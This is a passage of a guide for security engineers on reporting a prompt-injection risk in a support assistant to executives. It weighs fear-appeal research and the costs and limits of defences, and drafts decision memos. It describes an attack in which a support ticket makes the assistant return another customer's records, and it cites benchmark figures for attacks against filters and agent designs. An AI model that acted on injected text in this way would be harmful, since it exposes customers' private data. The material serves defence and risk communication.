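> If we launch the assistant as it is, we estimate that leaks will cost us about $244,000 a year on average. We expect no leak in most years, but any leak that does happen has a 5% chance of costing more than $2.4 million. Our estimate of how often leaks will happen is mostly judgement.

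In a conversation, "about a quarter of a million dollars a year" is precise enough. If the finance chief asks where the number comes from, the tester can show the two ranges, explain who supplied them and why, and ask which range the finance chief would change.

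## Why a threat should come with a remedy

After hearing the tester's estimate, an executive knows that leaks could cost the firm about a quarter of a million dollars a year, but not what to do about them. Engineers often hear that they should never present a risk without a mitigation. This advice has a psychological theory behind it, but the evidence supports only part of it.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

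A fear appeal is a message that warns people of a danger to make them follow a recommendation. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, uses a theory called the extended parallel process model to explain why some of these messages work and others fail. In the model, a person responds like this:

1. They judge the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message.
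2. If they feel threatened, they judge the remedy. They consider whether it works, which psychologists call response efficacy, and whether they could carry it out, which is self-efficacy. If the message doesn't mention a remedy, they rely on what they already believe.
3. If the remedy seems good enough, they act against the danger. Somebody worried about skin cancer starts using sunscreen.
4. If it doesn't, they manage their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

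A more serious threat makes people more willing to act until, in their minds, it begins to outweigh the remedy. Witte calls this the critical point. Beyond it, they stop trying to deal with the danger and deal only with their fear.

A good remedy is not enough if people don't feel threatened. In 1988, the US government urged most households to test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people tested, because they underestimated how serious radon was and believed their own homes had less of it than average.

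Reassurance can fail too. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, European authorities told the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened.

If the model applies to executives, telling them only that the support assistant can leak records and that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection may lead them to conclude that the tester is exaggerating or that all software has such problems. Either conclusion would make the launch feel safer, even though the assistant could still leak records.

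### What happens without a remedy

Meta-analyses that combine many experiments on fear appeals include *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) and *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022). They report effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means the typical person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

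| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of a more frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies that measured behaviour | 0.31 when efficacy was high; no effect when it was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples with 27,372 people; attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 overall; 0.43 with a statement about efficacy, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons with 19,736 people; intentions and behaviour | 0.31 overall; 0.35 if the message said that the remedy works, 0.18 if it didn't mention this |

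All three found that frightening messages work better with a remedy, but they disagree about what happens without one. Peters and colleagues found that a threat alone had no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a smaller but still positive effect, and no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Kok, Peters and colleagues continued the dispute in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), arguing that frightening people changes their behaviour only in rare circumstances.

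The disagreement comes partly from what each team counted. Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did, which left them with very few. Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, most published since 2020, reports that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. However, the only study that measured behaviour found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

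People's existing beliefs may also matter. Most people know about sunscreen, so a warning about skin cancer can work without mentioning it. An executive who has just heard of prompt injection has no such knowledge, and may need to hear about the remedy more than the people in these experiments did. This follows from Witte's model, but the meta-analyses did not test it.

The figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come from different studies, which may have differed in more than the remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore also looked at 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, that varied the remedy within the same experiment. Frightening messages with a remedy did much better, with a d of 0.79. But some of the weaker messages cast doubt on the remedy instead of simply leaving it out, which probably made the difference larger.

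An HIV experiment by Smerecnik and Ruiter, included in both of the larger meta-analyses, shows how much wording might matter. Some participants read that they could prevent infection by using a condom, while others read that infection was possible even with one. Making the message more frightening strengthened people's intentions considerably when it presented condoms as effective (d = 0.76), but had a slightly negative effect when it cast doubt on them (d = −0.19). Each comparison included only 30 people, so the exact figures mean little. Both statements about condoms are true, and an engineer explaining a security risk has a similar choice. The engineer has to admit that a restriction won't remove every risk, but should first explain what it would prevent.

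Bigsby and Albarracín found no measurable benefit from also reassuring people that they could act. Only one of the 84 manuscripts they analysed had varied this reassurance separately, so the analysis may have missed a benefit. An engineer can probably leave out "this will be easy" but should say what the change would achieve.

### Warnings about security

Experiments on computer security are closer to the tester's problem. Van Bavel and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of message on 2,024 internet users in five European countries. One described what could happen to people who behaved carelessly online, and the other explained how to reduce the risk. Both led to safer behaviour, but the advice worked better, and adding the threat to it did not improve behaviour further.

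*When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with nearly 1,500 people. A prominent, threatening warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to act than a less prominent, milder one. But the differences between the versions explained only about 2% to 3% of the variation in people's answers, and people did not feel significantly more vulnerable.

Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies*, examined 97 papers and concluded that users need to know about a risk without becoming anxious, and need advice they can act on. They describe mixed findings from earlier research. One study of phishing found that people's behavior was not predicted by how severe they thought the consequences were. Another found that more anxious people were more likely to take action against a security threat.

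Most of this research concerns individuals' habits, and none of the three meta-analyses shows how a manager would respond. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, 202 of the 248 samples received messages about health, and about half of Bigsby and Albarracín's samples were aged 18 to 22. People who use sunscreen protect themselves and need nobody's permission, but the executive at the software firm would spend the company's money, mainly to protect customers, and might have to explain a late launch to colleagues.

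Fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for those they must repeat, such as exercising (0.21). This is mildly encouraging because approving a product change is a single action, though it may cost far more than a vaccination.

A remedy can also fail because of its cost. By Andrew Harris's account, that is why Microsoft's product team refused his temporary solution.

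### How security chiefs use fear

Interviews with security chiefs show how some of them use fear with executives. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) reports 21 interviews, held from October 2019 to July 2020, with 15 CISOs and six senior leaders at 18 publicly listed companies, most of them multinational.

Several CISOs frightened their superiors on purpose. One ran simulated attacks with the executive committee and said, in cruder words, that these terrified its members. Another said that fear came with the question "so what are you doing about it", and wanted to give senior colleagues a "level of comfort". This CISO said they explained what an attack might cost, what the company needed to do about it and how much that would cost. A third described attacks on other companies and then explained why the same might not happen to theirs.

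These CISOs follow the model by presenting a threat and then a remedy, but the interviews don't show whether this led to better decisions. An executive who feels reassured by the remedy may also stop asking questions before anyone has fixed the problem.

Leaders can also get tired of alarm. One chief executive tried to avoid "shroud-waving at ourselves the whole time", because people then stop taking the subject seriously. A CISO said people can put up with only so much, and another CISO recalled a chief executive who became very angry when told about the company's security risks. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes 1953 research by Janis and Feshbach that identified aggression towards the communicator as one reaction to a frightening message, alongside inattention and avoidance.

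Da Silva and Jensen use the term "cyber sophistry" for self-serving conduct by CISOs. A CISO interprets threats that the board can't assess, and may expect to lose their job after a serious attack. Predicting ever more sophisticated threats can make the CISO look indispensable and strengthen their case for whatever they want to do. CISOs therefore have an incentive to exaggerate threats, even though they may also filter their reports to make their own performance look better.

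The interviews are better evidence that CISOs could do this than that they do. One CISO said it would be very easy to mislead the board because its members don't know enough, but said so to explain why honesty mattered. The link between gloomy predictions and job security is mostly the researchers' interpretation. Da Silva, a practising CISO, may have understood the interviewees unusually well, but may also have read his own experience into their answers.

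Even so, an engineer should expect some suspicion. One of the chief executives said they had to judge "on the fly" whether somebody was "bullshitting".

### Exaggeration and understatement

Research offers little support for engineers exaggerating a threat to get a quick decision. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no benefit from the additional fear in 21 comparisons between highly and moderately frightening messages. The estimated effect was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so a modest gain or loss is still possible.

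Exaggeration is also likely to be found out. The software firm estimates that about 78% of years would pass without a leak. If the tester announces that a leak will happen in the first year, they will probably be wrong, and the executive will remember this when the tester reports the next weakness. Colleagues who know that an engineer exaggerates will discount even accurate warnings. The engineer may then exaggerate more to compensate, which leads colleagues to discount the warnings further.

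Understatement is more tempting because people like to hear it. A tester who calls a leak "very unlikely" helps the launch go ahead, but the firm's estimate implies about a 22% chance of a leak in the first year. If one happens, the executive will have accepted a risk that the tester understated, and can fairly ask what else the tester played down.

Engineers can also exaggerate the remedy. Because they know a warning needs one, they might present a filter that blocks only the tested wording as if it solved the problem.

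None of the studies above measured how exaggeration or understatement affects trust over several years, so the case against both rests on reasoning and a few remarks from leaders. Da Silva and Jensen suggest that companies treat a CISO more like a weather forecaster, who advises on the level of risk and doesn't promise safety. They think a forecaster could survive one bad forecast but probably not a series. The tester's ranges and saved estimates suit the forecaster's role.

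### When nobody has a remedy

Telling engineers to bring a solution with every problem can keep serious problems hidden. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees and found that keeping quiet about problems at work was very common. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen negatively. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson identified five beliefs that discourage people from speaking up, including the belief that they need solid data or a solution first. A manager who says "don't bring me problems, bring me solutions" confirms that belief.

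A rule against reporting problems without solutions would be especially harmful in security. The person who finds a weakness is often a tester who didn't build the product and may not know how to change it. The weaknesses that are hardest to fix would stay hidden the longest, and some of those could be the most serious. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so an engineer who took the rule literally might never report it.

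The research on fear doesn't justify keeping quiet either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that warnings without a remedy still had some effect. If Peters and colleagues are right, such a warning may achieve nothing, but neither would silence. The risk owner may also know of a remedy that the engineer doesn't. For example, a contract may allow a later launch, or another team may have solved the same problem.

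Defenders of the advice can reply that a remedy doesn't have to be a permanent fix. Switching a feature off, limiting it to a few test users or postponing the launch would reduce the risk while the developers look for something better. Paying for an investigation can also count as a remedy. In the fear appeal studies, messages that recommended finding out about a danger, for example through cancer screening, worked about as well as those that recommended preventing one. The effects were 0.35 and 0.27, too close to tell apart.

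This reply answers most of the objection, but an investigation only helps the firm understand the risk. If the assistant is already answering tickets, customers remain exposed until somebody acts on the results. An engineer who asks for an investigation should also ask to keep the feature off until the investigation is finished, or make clear that the firm would be accepting the risk in the meantime.

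Some engineers won't know of even an interim step, or won't know whether a proposed one would break something else. They should report a serious risk as soon as they can demonstrate it, say that they have no remedy, and ask who could help find one. Managers can make this easier by thanking people for such reports and taking on the search for a remedy themselves.

The tester at the software firm is in a better position, because the developers think they can limit the assistant to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket. The tester adds this to the warning:

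> Anyone who can send us a support ticket can make the assistant reply with another customer's records. If we launch it as it is, we estimate that leaks will cost us about $250,000 a year on average, although most years should have none. Limiting the assistant to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket would prevent most of these leaks, but blocking the wording we tested would not. If the limit isn't ready in time, we could launch the assistant without access to customer records and have employees answer the tickets that need them.

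The developers have not yet worked out how long the change would take, so the tester leaves out a date instead of guessing one.

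## Choosing a mitigation and stating its cost, date and remaining risk

The developers at the software firm now look for ways to stop the support assistant from sending out other customers' records. For each option, the executive needs to know what it prevents, what it costs to build and run, what the product loses and what could still go wrong. Some risk always remains because a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data.

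### Giving the assistant fewer permissions

David C recommends that a model processing somebody's text have only that person's privileges, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a company can't use the company's payment system, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to use it either.

A customer of the software firm may see their own records and nobody else's. The developers could give the assistant the same limits:

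1. The customer signs in before writing a ticket, and the application notes which account they used.
2. When the model asks for a customer's records, ordinary program code compares the requested account with the one the application noted.
3. If they match, the code fetches the records. If they don't, it refuses and logs the attempt.

As long as this code is correct, no wording in a ticket can get around the check, because the model doesn't perform it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) suggests a similar limit for a furniture shop's chatbot, so that one customer can't make it return another customer's order.

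The firm has to verify who sent an email, because anyone can forge the sender's address. A customer who writes by email would have to sign in before the assistant opens any records.

This kind of change often takes weeks rather than months and costs little to run. The product can no longer answer legitimate questions about several accounts at once, such as those from an accountant who looks after five of the firm's customers. Someone who steals a customer's password can still get that customer's records.

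The rule is harder to apply when a model reads text from two people. If a customer pastes a stranger's message into a ticket, the rule, applied strictly, limits the model to the privileges both people share, which may be none. Under the same rule, an email assistant could not open its user's calendar while reading a stranger's invitation, which would make it nearly useless.

Giving an agent narrower tasks may also reduce the risk. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks on AI agents, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks without any defence. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the tasks that left the most up to the agent, and 13.9% of the time on fully specified ones. Each group contained few cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is still a reason for a product manager to prefer an assistant that answers five kinds of question to one that "helps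 with anything".

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Some products have to read untrusted text and use powerful tools in the same task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for such products, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm.

| Design | How it works | What remains possible, or what the product loses |
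|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The product can't handle requests that the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model decides on its actions before it reads any outside text | A malicious calendar entry can't add an action, but it can change the content of an email the agent already planned to send |
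| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a simple answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still falsify its own answer, and some tasks don't divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools but never sees outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools | The second model can still write something misleading or harmful, which may end up in an email |
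| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program for the task, and the program then handles the outside text | As with a fixed plan, the text can alter the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes the answer | The answer can't take account of anything in the request that the first step didn't pass on |

Map-reduce would suit the recruiter's system from the CV example. If a separate model scored each CV and could return only a number, hidden text in one CV might still get that candidate a high score but could not affect the other candidates' scores.

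These designs limit what an attacker can do even when the model is fooled. They also make the agent less flexible, and researchers disagree about how much. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is a working version of the "code, then execute" design. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that on the same test CaMeL let no attack through but completed less than half as many normal tasks as an unprotected agent.

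*AgentSys* presents a competing system that did slightly better than the unprotected agent in its designers' own test. They ran the comparison on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that may have struggled to write the programs CaMeL needs. A firm couldn't tell from either figure what its own product would lose. To find out, its developers would have to run a few hundred old tickets through a prototype and count how many it can still answer.

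*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a wider view of the costs. It reviewed 41 published defences:

- 33 need extra computing.
- Seven require a large change to the agent's structure, while 22 can be plugged in from outside.
- Ten need a person to step in.
- 34 can't handle tasks in which the user tells the agent to act on what it finds, for example to follow the instructions in a file.

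The researchers also tested several defences on GPT-4o-mini. Task Shield made the agent take about three times as long. Progent stopped nearly every attack that tried to make the agent use a forbidden tool, but the agent then completed fewer than 30% of its normal tasks. The agent with Progent was also faster than the unprotected agent because it refused so many requests early on. A supplier could truthfully advertise such a product as secure and fast, even though it fails most of its normal tasks.

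The tested defences did much worse when an attack used a permitted tool and changed only the details passed to it, such as an account number. The tester's ticket was an attack of this kind, since the assistant was supposed to use the customer lookup and only the account was wrong. A defence that checks which tool the model uses, but not whose records it looks up, would not have stopped the leak.

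### Asking a person to approve

A person can approve consequential actions, such as payments, before the application carries them out. This is quick to build, but it slows the product down, and someone has to keep approving actions for as long as the product exists. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive person can miss data that an attacker has hidden in an email using invisible characters.

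The right person to ask depends on who might attack. An email assistant can ask its user, who has good reason to refuse a strange request. The support assistant can't ask the customer who wrote the ticket, because that customer may be the attacker. A firm employee would have to check whether the records in each reply belong to that customer.

Approval works best for a few important actions that are easy to judge. An employee can decide whether to refund $900 to a customer, but someone who has to approve hundreds of database commands a day will soon stop reading them.

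### Filters, and products that claim to stop prompt injection

A filter examines text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. A firm can buy one and connect it without rebuilding its own product, which makes it attractive shortly before a launch. David C tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

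*AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model than GPT-4o-mini. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without the filter, and never with it. But the filter reduced the agent's success on normal tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. When *AutoDojo* generated new attacks against the filtered agent, 8.2% of them succeeded.

An executive who saw only the results for the fixed attacks would think the filter was perfect. Before buying a filter, the firm should ask the supplier how it performed against attackers who adapted to it, and how many ordinary requests it blocked. The engineer can check the supplier's answer about ordinary requests in an afternoon by running old tickets through the filter.

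Developers can also try to make injection harder by marking outside text as data in the prompt. David C considers this worthwhile, and it costs almost nothing. In the tests for *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, such methods hardly slowed the agent or made it less useful, but added very little security. They are sensible extras, but a report to an executive shouldn't present them as the answer to a serious weakness.

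### Monitoring

Monitoring can reveal an attack before it grows, but it doesn't prevent the first leak. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which may mean logging everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. Attackers usually need several attempts to get the wording right, so failed requests can help identify them early.

Alerts work much better once the assistant has fewer permissions. Today, a request for another customer's records looks like any other lookup. After the restriction, it would cause an error that almost never happens by accident, so the application could alert an employee each time. In the leak whose cost the firm estimated, an alert might stop the attacker after one or two customers instead of 20.

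Logging and alerting would not reduce what the product can do, but the firm would have to pay for storage and for someone to answer the alerts, including at weekends. The logs would also contain customer data, so the firm would have to protect them too.

### Leaving the feature out

Only removing a feature eliminates the risk it creates. Removal is usually inexpensive, but the firm loses the feature's benefit. It can be temporary. For example, the tester suggested launching the support assistant without access to customer records until the restriction is ready.

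A product manager may fear that a three-week delay to a feature will turn into a year. This has happened publicly at one of the largest software companies.

### How Microsoft delayed Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall regularly takes screenshots and uses AI on the computer itself to make them searchable. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June. According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), almost nobody outside the company had tested it, because Microsoft wanted a surprise for launch day.

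The objections were not about prompt injection. Recall kept passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files, as ITPro's *Third time lucky?* describes, and it took pictures of credit card numbers. The UK's data protection regulator also asked questions, according to ITPro's *Recall arrives for Intel and AMD devices after months of controversy*. Microsoft then changed its plans several times:

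- On 7 June 2024, it decided to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to require Windows Hello, its face, fingerprint or PIN sign-in, and to encrypt the search index. It kept the June release date (Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024)).
- On 13 June, it cancelled the general release and promised a version for volunteer testers "in the coming weeks".
- On 27 September, it described a redesign in Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Recall would now process the pictures in a protected part of the computer's memory and decrypt them only after the user signed in. Users could also remove Recall entirely. An internal team had spent months attacking the design, and an outside company had tested it too.
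- On 22 November, the testers received the new version, as Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) announced.
- On 25 April 2025, Microsoft released Recall to all Copilot+ PCs, still with the label "preview" (Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025)).

The "coming weeks" turned out to be 23 weeks, and the general release came about ten months late. Microsoft has not said what the delay cost. Some of the redesign would have taken months anyway, but outside testers could have found the unprotected files before Microsoft announced a date.

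The dispute over Recall's security continued after the redesign. In April 2026, GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* reported that the security researcher Alexander Hagenah had published a new tool for extracting Recall's pictures. He said any malicious program in the user's own account could copy the pictures as they passed through memory. The encrypted store itself was solid, according to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*. Microsoft said the tool did not break through any security boundary, as The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports.

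Both sides have a point. A program running in a user's account can usually read what that user can read. But in September 2024 Microsoft wrote that the design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, and that it was committed to security "against even the most sophisticated attacks". If Microsoft had said plainly that Recall could not protect people whose computers were already infected, Hagenah's tool would have surprised fewer people.

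Recall's future is unclear. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and wanted to develop the idea further. In April, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, according to GeekWire. By October, Microsoft was testing a separate app in which users manually choose what to add (TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*). In November, a brief German report, *Windows 11* (2026), said that Microsoft apparently plans to offer Recall more widely after some changes.

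### Estimating the time honestly

Optimistic schedules are common. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Their average estimate if everything went as badly as it possibly could was only 49 days. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003) found that 60% to 80% of software projects took more time or work than planned, with an average overrun in work of 30% to 40%.

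These surveys are old, and they cover whole projects rather than small changes. AI tools now write much of the code at many companies, but faster programmers still have to wait for reviews, tests and other teams. The firm's own records are a better guide than either survey. If the last five changes to the customer database each took twice as long as planned, the next one probably will too.

The software firm's developers think the restriction will take one engineer three weeks. The tester asks for a 90% range, as for the losses, and the developers say two to six weeks. They explain that writing the code takes only a few days, and that most of the time is for testing it against old tickets and handling customers who write from an address the firm doesn't recognise.

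The tester then asks what the developers are waiting for. The team that runs the sign-in system has to supply the verified account and hasn't yet agreed to. The head of support has to decide what happens to the accountant with five clients. Either could delay the work by weeks without adding to the hours it takes, and adding engineers wouldn't shorten the wait. The estimate should therefore name both dependencies and the person responsible for each.

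Running costs are easy to forget because they come out of somebody else's budget. The restriction needs a short test whenever the firm changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool. Having employees approve replies costs much more. If the assistant writes 50,000 replies a year that contain customer records, and checking each one takes three minutes, the firm needs 2,500 hours of work, which costs $125,000 a year at $50 an hour.

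### Comparing the support assistant's options

The firm can now compare its options over the first year. All the inputs are invented, including the share of the risk each measure removes. Without any change, the expected loss is the $244,000 the firm estimated earlier. An engineer-week costs $5,000, and each week without the lookup also costs $5,000 because employees have to answer those tickets.

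| Option | Cost of the measure | Benefit forgone | Cut in risk | Expected loss that remains | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | $0 | $0 | 0% | $244,000 | $244,000 |
| Limit the lookup to the verified sender, and keep it off until then | $15,000 | $15,000 | 90% | $24,400 | $54,400 |
| Have employees approve replies that contain records | $125,000 | $0 | 70% | $73,200 | $198,200 |
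| Add a filter | $40,000 | $0 | 30% | $170,800 | $210,800 |

The restriction is by far the cheapest, at about $54,000. It also has the lowest running costs, so its advantage grows in later years.

A finance chief who doubts the $244,000 estimate can still agree with this choice. The restriction costs $30,000, including the forgone benefit, and removes 90% of the expected loss, so it pays for itself if that loss is more than $30,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $33,300 a year. The firm's estimate is 7.3 times that, so the restriction would still pay for itself if the estimate were seven times too high. Approval by employees stops paying for itself if the estimate is more than about 1.4 times too high, and the filter if it is more than about 1.8 times too high.

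The 90% is also a guess, and the developers may be overestimating their own solution. But the restriction would remain the cheapest option even if it removed only a third of the expected loss. The restriction could also take longer than planned. If it took six weeks, it would cost $60,000 instead of $30,000, for a total of about $84,000. Employees' approval would become cheaper only if the restriction took more than 17 weeks. Recall took longer than that, so the firm should set a date to review the choice.

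Two of the zeros in the table are too low, because approval would slow down replies and a filter would block some harmless tickets. The lookup is worth about $260,000 a year to the firm. If the filter blocked one useful lookup in ten, that would add $26,000 to the filter's total and make it barely better than doing nothing.

If the firm left the lookup out for the whole year, it would give up the same $260,000. That is slightly more than the $244,000 it expects to lose by launching as planned. The difference is far too small to trust, so without the restriction the firm can't really tell whether the lookup is worth having.

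The measures can be combined, but each added measure has less loss left to prevent. After the restriction, a filter that removed 30% of the remaining $24,400 would cost $40,000 and save about $7,300 a year. The tester leaves out the filter and suggests an alert for refused lookups, because the restriction will log them anyway.

The tester can now describe the preferred option:

> One engineer can limit the assistant to the records of the customer who signed in. We expect this to take three weeks, but it could take six. The timing depends on the sign-in team, which has not yet confirmed that it can help. The assistant can launch on the planned date without the customer lookup, and employees will answer the tickets that need it. If the work takes three weeks, the work and the delay will cost about $30,000 in total. We estimate that the limit will prevent 90% of the expected loss, leaving about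 $24,000 a year. Someone who steals a customer's password could still get that customer's records.

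## Asking for a decision

The tester now knows what could happen, what it might cost and which change to recommend, but has not yet asked anybody for anything. Many engineers would stop here and send the product manager a report like this:

> For awareness: testing has found a prompt injection risk in the support assistant that could affect customer data. We suggest that the team consider suitable controls before launch. Happy to discuss.

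The product manager can agree with all of this and still launch the assistant unchanged. A decision ask is a request that the decision maker approve, choose or refuse one thing by a stated date. A good one has six parts, and leaving out any of them makes the decision easier to postpone.

| Part | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|
| One named decision maker | Five people receive the report, and each assumes that another will answer |
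| One thing to approve | Everyone agrees to "consider suitable controls", and nobody has to do anything |
| A date | The launch arrives before the answer does |
| Two or three real options, including doing nothing | The product manager asks what else the firm could do, which takes another meeting |
| A recommendation | The product manager has to weigh evidence they know less about than the tester, and asks for more analysis |
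| What happens if nobody answers | Silence costs the reader nothing, and the assistant launches as it is |

The table is based on reasoning, because the research on why people put off decisions is mostly about shoppers and its best-known explanation may be wrong. Tversky and Shafir argued in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people are more likely to defer when their options force a difficult trade-off, but forty later replications, with 26,703 participants, cast doubt on this. An engineer therefore has no good reason to hide a real alternative just to keep the choice simple.

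*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) examines another possible cause, the importance of the decision. If people wait longer when a decision seems important, calling the support assistant's weakness "critical" could delay the answer.

Some evidence supports offering more than one option. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, followed 356 decisions by managers in the United States and Canada for two years. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions, but when they did, the success rate rose from 56% to 70%. Nutt counted a decision as successful if the organisation put it to use, whether or not it was wise. Managers who looked at several options may also have had more time or easier problems.

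Nutt also found that listing problems makes people defensive, because they expect to be blamed. A request should therefore start with what the engineer wants to happen and leave out who gave the assistant too much access.

### The memo

The software firm's product manager is called Helen Marsh, and the executive in charge of the product is Paul Dean. The launch is on Monday 1 March. The tester writes:

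> To Helen Marsh, product manager: Please approve launching the support assistant on 1 March with record lookup off, and assigning one engineer for three weeks to limit the lookup to the signed-in customer's records. If you haven't decided by Wednesday 24 February, I will ask Paul Dean to decide before the launch. Anyone who can send us a ticket can make the assistant reply with another customer's records. We demonstrated this with one customer's records, and blocking the wording we tested won't stop other wordings. Keeping lookup off until the limit works would cost an estimated $54,000 in the first year, including leaks, and employees would answer tickets that need records. Doing the same work with lookup on would cost about the same, but records would stay exposed until it is finished. Leaving lookup on with no limit would cost an estimated $244,000. I recommend keeping it off because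 the work may run late. It could take six weeks, and the sign-in team hasn't confirmed that it can help. Leaving it on needs Paul's approval because it puts customers' data at risk. Our estimate of how often leaks would happen is mostly judgement.

The memo combines the requests for a launch setting and an engineer because the lookup cannot safely be restored without the engineer's work. Helen can approve both herself, but she cannot accept the risk of a data leak on behalf of the whole firm, so the memo identifies the choices that belong to Paul.

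### Shorter versions

Helen approves the recommendation. The limit will still leave some risk, and only Paul can accept that, so his version asks for something different:

> The support assistant will launch on 1 March without access to customers' records, because a test showed that anyone who can send us a ticket could get another customer's records. One engineer will limit the assistant to the signed-in customer's records, which should take three weeks but could take six. We estimate, mostly from judgement, that leaks after that will cost about $24,000 a year on average. We expect none in most years, but a single leak could cost more than $600,000. Please tell us by Friday 12 March whether you accept this risk. The assistant won't have access to records until you accept it and the limit has passed its test.

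The board gets one line in its next regular report:

> We found before launch that the support assistant could disclose customers' records, so we launched it without access to them. Before we restore that access, Paul Dean will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This line is for awareness only, which is fine here because the possible loss is within the board's limits and the board has nothing to decide.

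| What the tester cut | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The term "prompt injection" and how a model reads text | Everywhere | Nobody needs it to choose. The technical report can go with the memo as an attachment |
| The filter, and approval of replies by employees | Everywhere | Each would cost more than three times as much as the recommended option. The tester keeps the figures ready in case Helen asks |
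| The 90% ranges | Everywhere | The warning that the estimate is mostly judgement tells Helen and Paul what to question |
| The possible cost of a single leak | Helen's memo | Her choice keeps the lookup off. Paul needs the figure because he is accepting the risk |
| The rejected options | Paul's version | Helen has already chosen |
| All amounts of money | The board's line | The board would need them only if the loss could exceed its limits |

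The tester kept two unwelcome points in all three versions: the assistant could disclose customers' records, and nobody should switch the lookup back on without a further step.

### How framing changes a choice

The tester can say that the limit would save the firm about $220,000 a year, or that the firm would lose that much more each year without it. The facts are the same, but people may respond differently to each wording.

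In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain result. Another group saw the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78% chose the gamble. Later researchers have repeated the result many times, usually with a smaller effect.

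This experiment suggests that always talking about losses could backfire, although engineers sometimes hear that they should do so because losses get attention. The recommended option costs $30,000 for certain, while launching the assistant unchanged is a gamble that costs nothing in about 78% of years. A product manager who thinks only about losses might prefer the gamble. Giving the total cost of each option, as the memo does, lets the reader compare them without either frame.

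Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed in *Reason-based choice* that people facing a difficult choice often construct reasons to justify it to themselves and to others. Helen may have to explain to the sales team why a feature is missing on launch day. "We launched on time, and no stranger could read your customers' records" is a true reason she can repeat to them.

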